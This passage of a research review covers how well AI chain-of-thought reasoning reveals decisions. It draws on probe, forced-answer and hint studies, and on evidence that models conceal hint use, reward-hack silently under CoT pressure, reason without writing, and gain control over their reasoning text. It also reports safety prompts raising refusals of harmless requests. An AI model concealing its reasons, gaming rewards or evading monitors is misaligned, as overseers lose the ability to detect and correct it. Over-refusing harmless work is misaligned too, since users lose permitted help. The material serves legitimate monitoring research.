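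Even a plan the agent has written down leaves only a brief trace in its activations. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured how much an agent's activations differed when researchers swapped its plan for another. Across 80 simulated household tasks, the difference shrank by a factor of 4.1 between the first and second actions after the swap. A probe is therefore most likely to detect a plan's influence right after the agent reads or writes it, and a monitor that checks ten steps later may need the plan's text.

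### What a successful probe proves

Reruns of a step share the same activations before the reasoning starts, so a probe on those activations can show at most how likely each outcome is. An agent has a predisposition if one outcome is more likely than the others. Its choice is settled only if reruns almost always end the same way, whatever reasoning they produce. An observer's predictions can be accurate on average even when some choices are still open.

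A probe can have a high AUC even when some of the agent's choices are still undecided. As an extreme example, suppose an agent always calls a tool on 45% of prompts, never calls one on another 45%, and does so half the time on the remaining 10%. A probe that reads these probabilities perfectly has an AUC of 0.995, but it can't predict what the agent will do on that last 10%, because the choice hasn't been made yet. The reasoning may matter most on those prompts. When Jia and colleagues compared only runs from the same state, the decision could be read from activations no earlier than from the text.

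*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes predicting properties of the current run from predicting how consistent reruns would be or how they would respond to a changed input. Measuring rerun behavior by resampling can take dozens to hundreds of runs per input, so the paper trains a predictor to estimate it. The probe studies of tool calls and answers did not measure how often reruns from the same prompt ended differently, so they show strong predispositions but not how many of the choices were already settled.

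A choice can also be stable in normal use but open to revision. On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues could predict answers almost perfectly before the CoT, yet a misleading CoT changed more than half of them in every model. The models had not written the misleading CoT and might seldom write anything like it, but an agent's context often contains text by others. If the bill-paying agent leans towards the account ending in 11 when it starts to reason, a persuasive sentence from the fraudster's message could still change which account it pays.

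A monitor can be useful even if the agent could still change its choice. If wrong payments usually follow a high probe score, the harness can hold the payment and ask the user. Before paying for access to activations, an operator should check how well a simple classifier predicts the same payments from the text of the prompt. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the operator can get the same early warning from the text alone.

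## Where the choice settles within the written reasoning

A probe applied before the chain of thought (CoT) can show which way an agent leans, but not whether its reasoning then changes the choice. To follow the choice through the text, researchers use forced answering, also called early answering. They cut off the CoT at some point, make the model answer immediately, and compare that answer with the one it gives after its full reasoning. Suppose the bill-paying agent writes twenty sentences of reasoning and then pays the account ending in 72. If it also names that account when stopped after the second sentence, it apparently didn't need the other eighteen to reach its choice.

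To calculate their determined share, Jia and colleagues also cut reasoning partway, but they let the agent continue from the cut. A forced answer shows what the agent would do if it had to act immediately, which can differ from what it would do if it kept reasoning. The agent might name the account ending in 72 if stopped after two sentences, even though it would usually have noticed the unfamiliar sender a few sentences later.

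### Cutting the reasoning and demanding an answer

The method goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cut CoTs after every sentence and asked a 175-billion-parameter model for the single most likely answer. On three sets of school-level science questions, the CoT changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time, and the answer given after a cut seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences. A CoT can change answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, the answers depended on the CoT more than on any other task except algebra, yet accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

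Those CoTs averaged four sentences, while current models often write hundreds or thousands of tokens. How researchers ask for the answer can also affect the result. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) uses two methods. One sends a new request with thinking switched off and includes the model's unfinished reasoning as quoted text. The other restores the unfinished reasoning as the model's own thinking. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared five wordings of the phrase used to elicit the answer and measured the model's uncertainty at successive points. The rank correlation between wordings averaged 0.62, so the overall shape of an uncertainty curve is more trustworthy than its exact values.

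### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers, a probe and a CoT monitor as ways to identify a model's final answer from its reasoning so far. It tested them on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

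An ordinary probe on a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used an attention probe, which learns how heavily to weigh each earlier token. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and either named an answer or reported that the reasoning did not yet indicate one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe assigned over 90% probability to the final answer from the first step onward.

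On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To compare them, the researchers calculated how fast each method's accuracy rose in each 5% of the reasoning. They then averaged the gap between the monitor's rate and that of the probe or the forced answers. An average near 0 means the text and the internal signal develop together.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
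|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1. For GPT-OSS, the value for hard questions was still about half that for easy ones, so difficulty does not explain everything. Model size also seems to matter, since among versions of DeepSeek-R1, answers to MMLU questions were readable earliest in the largest model and latest in the smallest.

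Part of the gap on easy questions arises because the monitor was instructed to report what the text indicated and not to solve the question itself. A capable observer could often have predicted the answer to a recall question without reading any reasoning, so the gap shows only that the text had not yet disclosed the answer. Boppana and colleagues don't treat performative reasoning as deliberate concealment. Training mainly rewards these models for the right final answer and doesn't particularly encourage them to state it early.

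Some visible hesitation did reflect real uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU questions, the monitor marked steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. But the link in time between these steps and shifts in the probe's prediction varied with the model, the questions and the size of the time window. Frequent backtracking therefore suggests that a response was uncertain overall, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the answer is changing at that moment.

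### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to look for the sentence at which an answer becomes stable. They tested three open-weight models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. After each sentence i they forced an answer and recorded pᵢ, the probability the model gave to the answer it preferred at that point. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise:

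Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = argmax Δᵢ

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.25 before any reasoning and 0.28, 0.30, 0.88 and 0.91 after its first four sentences. The rises are 0.03, 0.02, 0.58 and 0.03, so the boundary is the third sentence.

Every CoT has a largest rise, so the formula would find a boundary even if confidence grew steadily. The evidence for a sharp step is the size of that rise, which in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to mathematics problems was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models frequently questioned and rechecked their answers, but forced answers stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this part of the text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

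The reasoning before the boundary did affect the answer. In many CoTs, the model was first confident of a different answer and then revised it, and these CoTs were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The researchers also altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. The two conditions aren't quite equal, because the model could still read all the correct work before the boundary when the errors came after it, but when the errors came before it, the researchers had removed the later text, in which the model might have caught them.

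Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended mainly on the model family, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasize problem difficulty. The choice of problems may explain part of this difference, since Scalena and colleagues dropped problems that a model could solve without reasoning. Their experiments also only forced models to give final answers to self-contained problems and did not test agents.

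Other studies define commitment differently. *Drop the Act* (2026), which extends forced answering to code and tool calls, places commitment at the first step where the forced answer is correct and counts every later step as performative. Suppose the bill-paying agent's forced answers after each of five steps are 72, 11, 72, 11 and 11, where 11 is the correct account. This definition puts commitment at the second step, although the agent changed its choice twice afterwards. An agent that never names the correct account has no commitment point, so the definition is poorly suited to finding when an agent settled on a harmful act.

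### Choosing a move in a grid

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, applied forced answering to actions. GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, moving one square at a time through a grid described in text. The researchers made it choose among the four directions at points throughout its reasoning. They define commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred direction stays the same for the rest of the reasoning.

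Across 1,276 moves, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. The researchers could identify an explicit statement of the choice in 753 moves. In all but one of these, the forced choice had settled before the statement appeared, by a median of 523 tokens.

The agent settled on a direction gradually, without the sharp step that Scalena and colleagues found. It switched its preferred direction six times on average before committing, and the probability of the direction it finally took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when the researchers looked only at the text before the agent first named a direction as its choice, so it did not come only from the agent repeating a direction it had already named.

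Researchers can identify this kind of commitment only in hindsight. It shows that one particular CoT did not change the choice again, but another continuation from the same point might have. Testing that would require reruns like those in the injection study.

The written reasoning can still affect the agent's choice after an early commitment. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the agent's reasoning with text written for a different move and forced it to act, its choice followed the new text. Editing the activations during the reasoning gave them much less control over the action.

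### Refusing or complying

Developers often hope that a model will use its reasoning to consider whether a request is harmful. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four open-weight reasoning models with thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses with thinking on and 32 with it off, and recorded whether the majority in each set refused. The two majorities matched for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

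Where the label did change, the models didn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With thinking on, three of them complied more often with both kinds, and GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

A probe on the model's activations at the first token of the thinking predicted the final label with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95, while the identity of that token predicted almost nothing. This control doesn't test whether the words of the prompt would have predicted the label as well as the probe did. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that some requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that a developer would want the model to decide early.

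They also cut the thinking at several points and sampled eight responses from each cut. If q is the share that refuse, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

4q(1 − q)

The measure of disagreement is 1 when half the responses refuse and 0 when all agree. After the first 20% of the thinking, its average was below 0.2 for every model. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a refusal rate of about 5% or 95%.

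In 15% to 34% of the sampled runs, the written reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 responses from before each switch and 100 from after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on how often the model refused, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the responses already agreed with one another. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the outcome in the same direction as the text.

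Adding safety reminders to the thinking did not fix this. A short safety primer lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.2% to 49.1% and reduced the number of turns in the model's thinking. All four models are moderate in size, and each experiment tested a single request, not an agent whose circumstances change during a run.

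### Fresh reasoning and old notes

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied such changing circumstances in *Computation, Not Memory*. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job toggled the lock on one file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The full history stayed in the context, but to know which files were locked, the agent had to combine the starting state with every later announcement.

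Reasoning before each command made both models much less likely to break the rule. Qwen3-8B broke it in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

Current reasoning models often discard the reasoning from earlier turns, so the researchers also tested the added effect of keeping it. They took 400 saved decisions per model and varied both conditions. The table shows rule-breaking commands per 100 decisions.

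| Model | Reasons before this command | Earlier reasoning removed | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 9.75 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Keeping old reasoning helped an agent that did no new reasoning, partly because that agent attempted fewer moves. It added little for an agent that did reason anew, except in episodes twice as long, where it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

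Notes can mislead a model when the facts change. In 75 cases per model, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked before an announced switch locked it. Acting without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when it had its notes and in 10 when the researchers removed them. The bill-paying agent could make the same mistake if it had noted that it may pay without asking and the user later withdrew that permission. New reasoning made both models respond more to the switch, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 cases. Numbering the announcements roughly halved such errors in a repeat of the test, which suggests that the model had been confusing new announcements with old ones.

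The benefit depended on the content of the reasoning. On one set of saved histories, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut rule-breaking from 49% of attempts to 6%, while an equal number of dots had almost no effect. A correct table of every lock cut rule-breaking only to 32%, and the model often moved files that the table listed as locked. Reasoning therefore both worked out the state of the locks and connected it to what the agent was allowed to do. In the grid, Okcu and colleagues similarly found that the agent's moves fitted its apparent beliefs better after reasoning, although a probe could locate its position less accurately.

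Mouseli and Moayedi also replaced agents' reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one file had the opposite lock status. When the swapped reasoning treated a locked file as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved that file in 43 of 114 cases, even though the record in its context showed the file was locked. It never moved the file when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3-8B's actions also followed the swapped reasoning after a lock had switched, but Qwen3.5-9B's actions then changed little in response to it.

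### Why reasoning matters in some tasks and not in others

These results are compatible because reasoning can contribute to a choice but finish contributing before the CoT ends. In Scalena and colleagues' mathematics problems, the first part of the CoT was necessary and the rest was not. If a forced answer stops changing halfway through the CoT, the reasoning in the first half may still have been essential.

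How much the written reasoning contributes to the answer depends partly on the difficulty of the task. A model can often recall a fact or recognise a dangerous request in the single pass it makes over the prompt, but it can't do a long calculation that way. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) measured how much the answer depends on the written reasoning by replacing the model's hidden states. On a scale where 1 is complete dependence, the result was close to zero for many question-answering items and reached 0.56 for some logic problems.

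Even on hard questions, written reasoning may change few answers if it can't supply the information the model lacks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) forced answers from a model trained to predict events. On 67% of questions, the forced answer matched the one the model usually gave after reasoning. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. A model predicting an election, for example, may gain little by thinking longer without fresh information.

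Conflict in the prompt can leave more of the decision to the reasoning. In the injection experiments, less of the outcome was settled by the time the agent finished reading when the planted text looked like a second user request than when it openly told the agent to ignore its instructions. Most prompts in the refusal study contain only one request, and the model's training already favours a particular response to it.

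A changing environment gives the agent more to reason about at every step. In the file task, a conclusion could be right when the agent wrote it and wrong two commands later, and the agent accounted for the change only by reasoning again. An agent may therefore need little reasoning to decide whether to accept a job but a lot to carry it out safely.

### What this means for a monitor that reads text

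A CoT monitor often recognises a choice well after the agent could have stated it. This delay matters little if the harness waits for the monitor's verdict, but it matters more if the monitor is meant to step in during the reasoning or if the agent never states its choice.

Expressions of doubt also tell a monitor little. If the bill-paying agent wonders whether to check with the plumber, that is weak evidence that it may still change its decision, especially near the end of a long CoT. An operator with access to the model can test this by forcing an action at that point. Forced answers from the forecasting model take 50 to 70 times less compute than full reasoning. However, a forced action shows only what the agent would do if stopped.

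In tasks like the file experiment, the reasoning is worth reading because the action depends on it. A monitor can check whether the latest reasoning takes account of the latest events. A correct statement several steps earlier is not enough, nor is a correct summary that the agent then ignores.

### Where probes and word statistics beat a reader

Ivanova and colleagues built nine tasks to find out what a language model misses when it reads a chain of thought. They compared GPT-5.2 as the reader with several probes and with TF-IDF, which scores a text by how often it uses particular words and gives more weight to rare ones. They tested each method on familiar material and on material unlike its training examples. On six of the nine tasks, the best of the probes and TF-IDF outperformed the best version of the GPT-5.2 reader.

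The clearest case was predicting whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers cut the reasoning at various points, resampled 50 continuations from each, and kept only the points where at least 45 continuations agreed on whether it would stop. All the probes had an AUC above 0.90 on unfamiliar material, while GPT-5.2 did worse than chance. GPT-5.2 predicted a stop in more than 90% of cases, although that was correct for only half of them. The examples all came just before Qwen stated an answer, so they looked like endings, but Qwen often went on to check its work again. In one chain of thought, it checked the same answer 13 times.

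The other tasks gave a more mixed picture.

| Question about the CoT | Result |
|---|---|
| Will Gemma 3 use a command to delete itself in its next reply? | Probes classified best, but GPT-5.2 ranked cases about as well |
| Did the model follow a hint attributed to a professor? | GPT-5.2 led on familiar material, an attention probe on unfamiliar material |
| Did the model agree only because the user stated a view? | Both did well on familiar material and fell to chance on unfamiliar material; word statistics held up best |
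| Is this CoT longer than usual for the prompt? | GPT-5.2 did better than most other methods |
| Is this answer unusual for the prompt? | Nearly every method was close to chance on unfamiliar material |

A simple score did about as well as the best methods at detecting whether the model gave way to a user's stated view, with an AUC of 0.83. To compute it, the researchers forced an answer after every sentence of the reasoning and measured how undecided the model was. They regard the score as a possible shortcut, since it may detect that the model was unsure rather than that it gave way.

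Probes and word statistics learned from many labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 had a task description and at most a few examples, so Ivanova and colleagues don't conclude that probes are better monitors in general. They also chose tasks on which readers fail. Most of these tasks are far from realistic uses, because language models already do well on realistic tasks. Each task used CoTs from only one model.

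A later paper on the testbed, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, gave the language models optimised prompts and added human reviewers, but both still often did no better than chance. No single method was best on every task. Combining all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

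## What the written reasoning leaves out

A monitor may overlook evidence in a CoT, as GPT-5.2 did in Ivanova and colleagues' tests. A better monitor might find that evidence, but it still couldn't read anything the model left out of the CoT.

A model can leave out the real reason for its decision. The bill-paying agent might cite a message's date when the word "verified" in the subject line had influenced it, which can mislead an investigator about what went wrong. A model can also leave out the steps it took to decide. If the agent compares the two messages entirely inside the network and writes only that it will now pay the bill, a monitor may have no useful evidence until the agent acts.

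Researchers detect missing reasons by introducing a known influence on the model's answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. They measure how much reasoning a model can leave unwritten by stopping it from writing any and seeing which problems it still solves.

### Planting a hint

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is the best-known hint experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a professor's supposed opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

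The score is the share of switched answers whose CoT mentions using the hint, corrected for answers that would have switched by chance. If a hint changes 40 answers and the CoT mentions using it for 10 of them, the uncorrected score is 25%.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning admitted this 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. For the hint about unauthorised access, the rates were 41% and 19%. Chains of thought that concealed a hint were longer on average than those that admitted using it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space.

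Anthropic trained models in environments with a planted flaw that let them earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. A monitor that looked for such mentions would have missed nearly all the exploits in those five environments.

However, a model can follow hints like these by copying a letter, which takes no reasoning. The results don't show whether it could also conceal the influence of information that takes reasoning to use.

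### The same test on models from 2026

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) examined this, but its version of the hint experiment covered only Gemini models. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

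Each model answered questions without a hint, with a simple hint and with a complex hint. The simple hint put a wrong answer in a metadata tag, and the complex hint gave a rule for working it out. For example, the complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and state that the correct option is (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

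Dhoot tested each model on 60 questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A model that can't answer a question may pick the hinted option by chance or have little basis for rejecting the hint. Filtering the questions this way roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the answer to a complex hint.

When given a simple hint, all 11 models chose the hinted wrong answer without saying they had followed the hint more often than they chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest difference was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. When models followed a complex hint, they wrote out the calculation.

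The rate of concealed following combines two behaviours:

concealed following = follow rate × share of followers that conceal

Suppose one model follows 60% of hints and conceals this in 20% of those cases, while another follows 15% and conceals this in 80%. Both models follow a hint and conceal it 12% of the time. But a monitor that catches every admission would catch 80% of the first model's hint-following and only 20% of the second's. Dhoot found no clear relation between following hints and concealing it. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed this at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 had the highest concealment rate but followed hints only moderately often.

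A CoT can also show that something is wrong without showing the cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 worked out that the answer should be A, then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." A monitor could flag the sudden change of goal without knowing where D came from. Steered models gave fewer such clues when they invented a fact to justify a tool call.

### Why a hard task should leave a trace

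The complex-hint results support Korbak and colleagues' necessity argument, that a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. They also argue that the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require advanced capabilities, and that a system able to cause them will probably rely on elaborate planning. If so, the CoT should be most informative about the most dangerous acts, and a model's failure to mention a metadata tag matters less than it seems.

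The necessity argument applies only to the steps that the harmful act itself requires. It is therefore compatible with Anthropic's study, which found that models admitted using hints less often on harder questions. A harder question gives the model more reason to copy the answer letter planted in the hint, but it doesn't make copying any harder.

Dhoot's experiment can't show that a model would have to reveal a complex hint. The models rarely followed such hints, perhaps because they couldn't work them out silently or perhaps because they weren't inclined to follow them. To separate ability from inclination, Dhoot measured how much each model needed its CoT to work out a hint:

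decode-necessity = accuracy with a CoT − accuracy when answering immediately

If a model works out 98% of hints with a CoT and 30% without one, its decode-necessity is the difference, 0.68. Nearly every model could work out nearly every hint with a CoT, so almost all the variation in decode-necessity came from how well the models did without one.

Whether a CoT was necessary depended on the model as well as the task. Almost all the models could solve short logic puzzles without one, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b could not. Most models needed a CoT to find the remainder of a product of two large numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. A developer who shows that one model has to write out its steps for a task therefore can't assume that the next model will have to.

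Making a task look harder didn't reliably increase the need for a CoT either. Within each type of hint, accuracy without a CoT hardly changed from the easiest level to the hardest. For multiplication, this may be because the remainder after division by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number, so 42098 × 4657 is no harder than 98 × 57 for a model that uses this shortcut. A task that seems to need a long calculation may have a short solution, and a safety argument based on its apparent difficulty would then be wrong.

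Models usually wrote out the calculation for a hint even when they could do it silently. Across all combinations of model and complex hint, models failed to mention the hint in no more than 30% of the cases where they followed it. Dhoot suspects that post-training produced this habit of writing the calculation down. The habit helps monitors, but further training could remove it, whereas a model can't simply drop text that it needs for its computation.

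The argument is also weaker when a difficult job contains an easy decision. Suppose a user asks an agent to migrate a company's payment software and forbids it to touch the live accounts. The agent may need to write thousands of words to work out the migration but none to decide that the rule doesn't apply, so its written reasoning may leave out why it set the rule aside.

Even reasoning that a model has to write down helps a monitor only if the monitor can understand it. A model could write its steps in a private code, or hide them in text that appears to be about something else (steganography). Dhoot's experiments didn't test for this. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports no evidence of steganographic reasoning and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

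### Training that removes the admission

Developers can unintentionally weaken a model's habit of stating its reasons. If training penalises the model for mentioning misconduct in its CoT, the model can avoid the penalty by stopping the misconduct or just leaving it out of the CoT.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card on a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. During training that put pressure on the CoT, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

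If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46 and admitted ones falling from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only admissions would conclude that the model was hacking less. In a comparable run where the CoT was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the CoT caused the decline in admissions.

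In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), OpenAI repeats its commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the CoTs of its frontier models. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that hiding the CoT from the training process and grading only the output is not a complete remedy, because there are two ways a model can still learn to omit bad behaviour from its CoT.

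Training a model to write harmless-looking outputs can make its reasoning look harmless too, in two ways. First, the model may generalise from outputs to reasoning, because the same network produces both. Second, each word depends on the words before it, so innocent-looking reasoning makes an innocent-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training reinforces the whole response, including the reasoning. The paper proposes a mitigation for each problem, and they improve the trade-off between monitorability and performance.

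### Problems solved with nothing written down

To measure what a model can do without a CoT, researchers require an immediate answer and record which problems it solves. They often express the result as a time horizon, the time a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, applied this method, developed by the evaluator METR, to easy mathematics problems. It fits a curve of the form

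P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to solve a problem, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. With h = 40 minutes and β = 1, the model would solve 80% of 10-minute problems, 50% of 40-minute problems and 20% of 160-minute problems.

The human times are often estimates. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a median participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Errors in these estimates directly affect the horizon.

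Taylor and colleagues at AISI also tested models on mathematics problems without written working, and measured difficulty by how long the problems would take a person. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on their results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested reached about six minutes.

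*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and reaches a similar figure. It estimates that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It cites AISI's mathematics estimate as 30 minutes, not 40, but either figure is at least five times the six-minute horizon of earlier models.

The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it often fails. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had saturated lowered the estimate to 9.2 minutes. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the tasks on which Astra did best.

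An earlier study, which used most of the same tasks and data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that time horizons without a chain of thought could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra passed 7 minutes in 2026, even with the saturated benchmarks removed.

Astra improved most clearly on tasks that require several dependent steps, such as following a chain of look-ups, solving puzzles and tracking another person's false beliefs. These gains directly affect the necessity argument because they extend the reasoning a model can do before it has to write anything, which makes them more worrying than better recall of facts would have been.

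Astra's 40-minute horizon comes from tests that put all the information in the prompt and require a short answer, so it doesn't show that Astra can silently plan any act that would take a person 40 minutes. An agent planning a break-in would also have to look things up and react to what it finds, and its tool calls would leave a record. But checking two account numbers, weighing a rule against a deadline or guessing whether a request is a test would take a person far less than 40 minutes, as would many of the decisions that monitors look for.

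### What makes models better at unwritten reasoning

Pachocki and colleagues found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a CoT. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text. Developers measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The term p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and in the study it was associated with better reasoning without a CoT.

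One plausible explanation is that people leave out steps when they write. A textbook may go straight from "17 × 24" to "408". To predict "408", the model must either do the multiplication inside the network or have memorized the result. Models that predict such text better would then do more calculation without writing it out.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for this link and argues that every improvement in perplexity makes models harder to monitor through their CoT. The post asks all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to time horizon without a CoT for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Part of the correlation could reflect other changes between model generations, such as larger size or better data. But a developer has the same problem whichever change is responsible, because they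 usually come together.

This creates a conflict between capability and oversight, because developers want lower perplexity, which makes models better at almost everything. A commenter on Dhoot's post suggests keeping models the same size and letting them write for longer, which would put more of the added reasoning into the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) offers some support, since longer CoTs were generally easier to monitor. But the commenter doubts that longer reasoning can replace size indefinitely.

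### From little control to much more

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought (CoTs) was reassuring. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, introduced CoT-Control, a test of more than 13,000 tasks developed with OpenAI. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the CoT, such as to reason in lowercase letters, or to answer a question about genetics without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

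The 13 models tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They had much less control over their chains of thought than over their final outputs. Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it, so they had understood it.

Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their CoT, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its CoT raised its score slightly. OpenAI searched automatically for prompts that increased control, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction. It concluded that control over the CoT was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but planned to report the level of control for every future frontier model as an early warning.

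The trade publication Forkast reports that models' control over their chain of thought, compared at matched lengths, rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words, which agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding about longer reasoning.

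The increase may have been less sudden than it looks from these numbers. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any other model current at the time. Nobody had noticed when it came out because CoT-Control did not yet exist. OpenAI's 15.4% was therefore the highest score among the models it had tested, not the limit for models of that period.

The findings on reinforcement learning also seem to conflict. In the March study, the score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math fell by more than a factor of ten during this training. In November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could increase control. The OLMo result comes from one small model trained on mathematics, and the effect may depend on what the training rewards, so a developer can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep control low.

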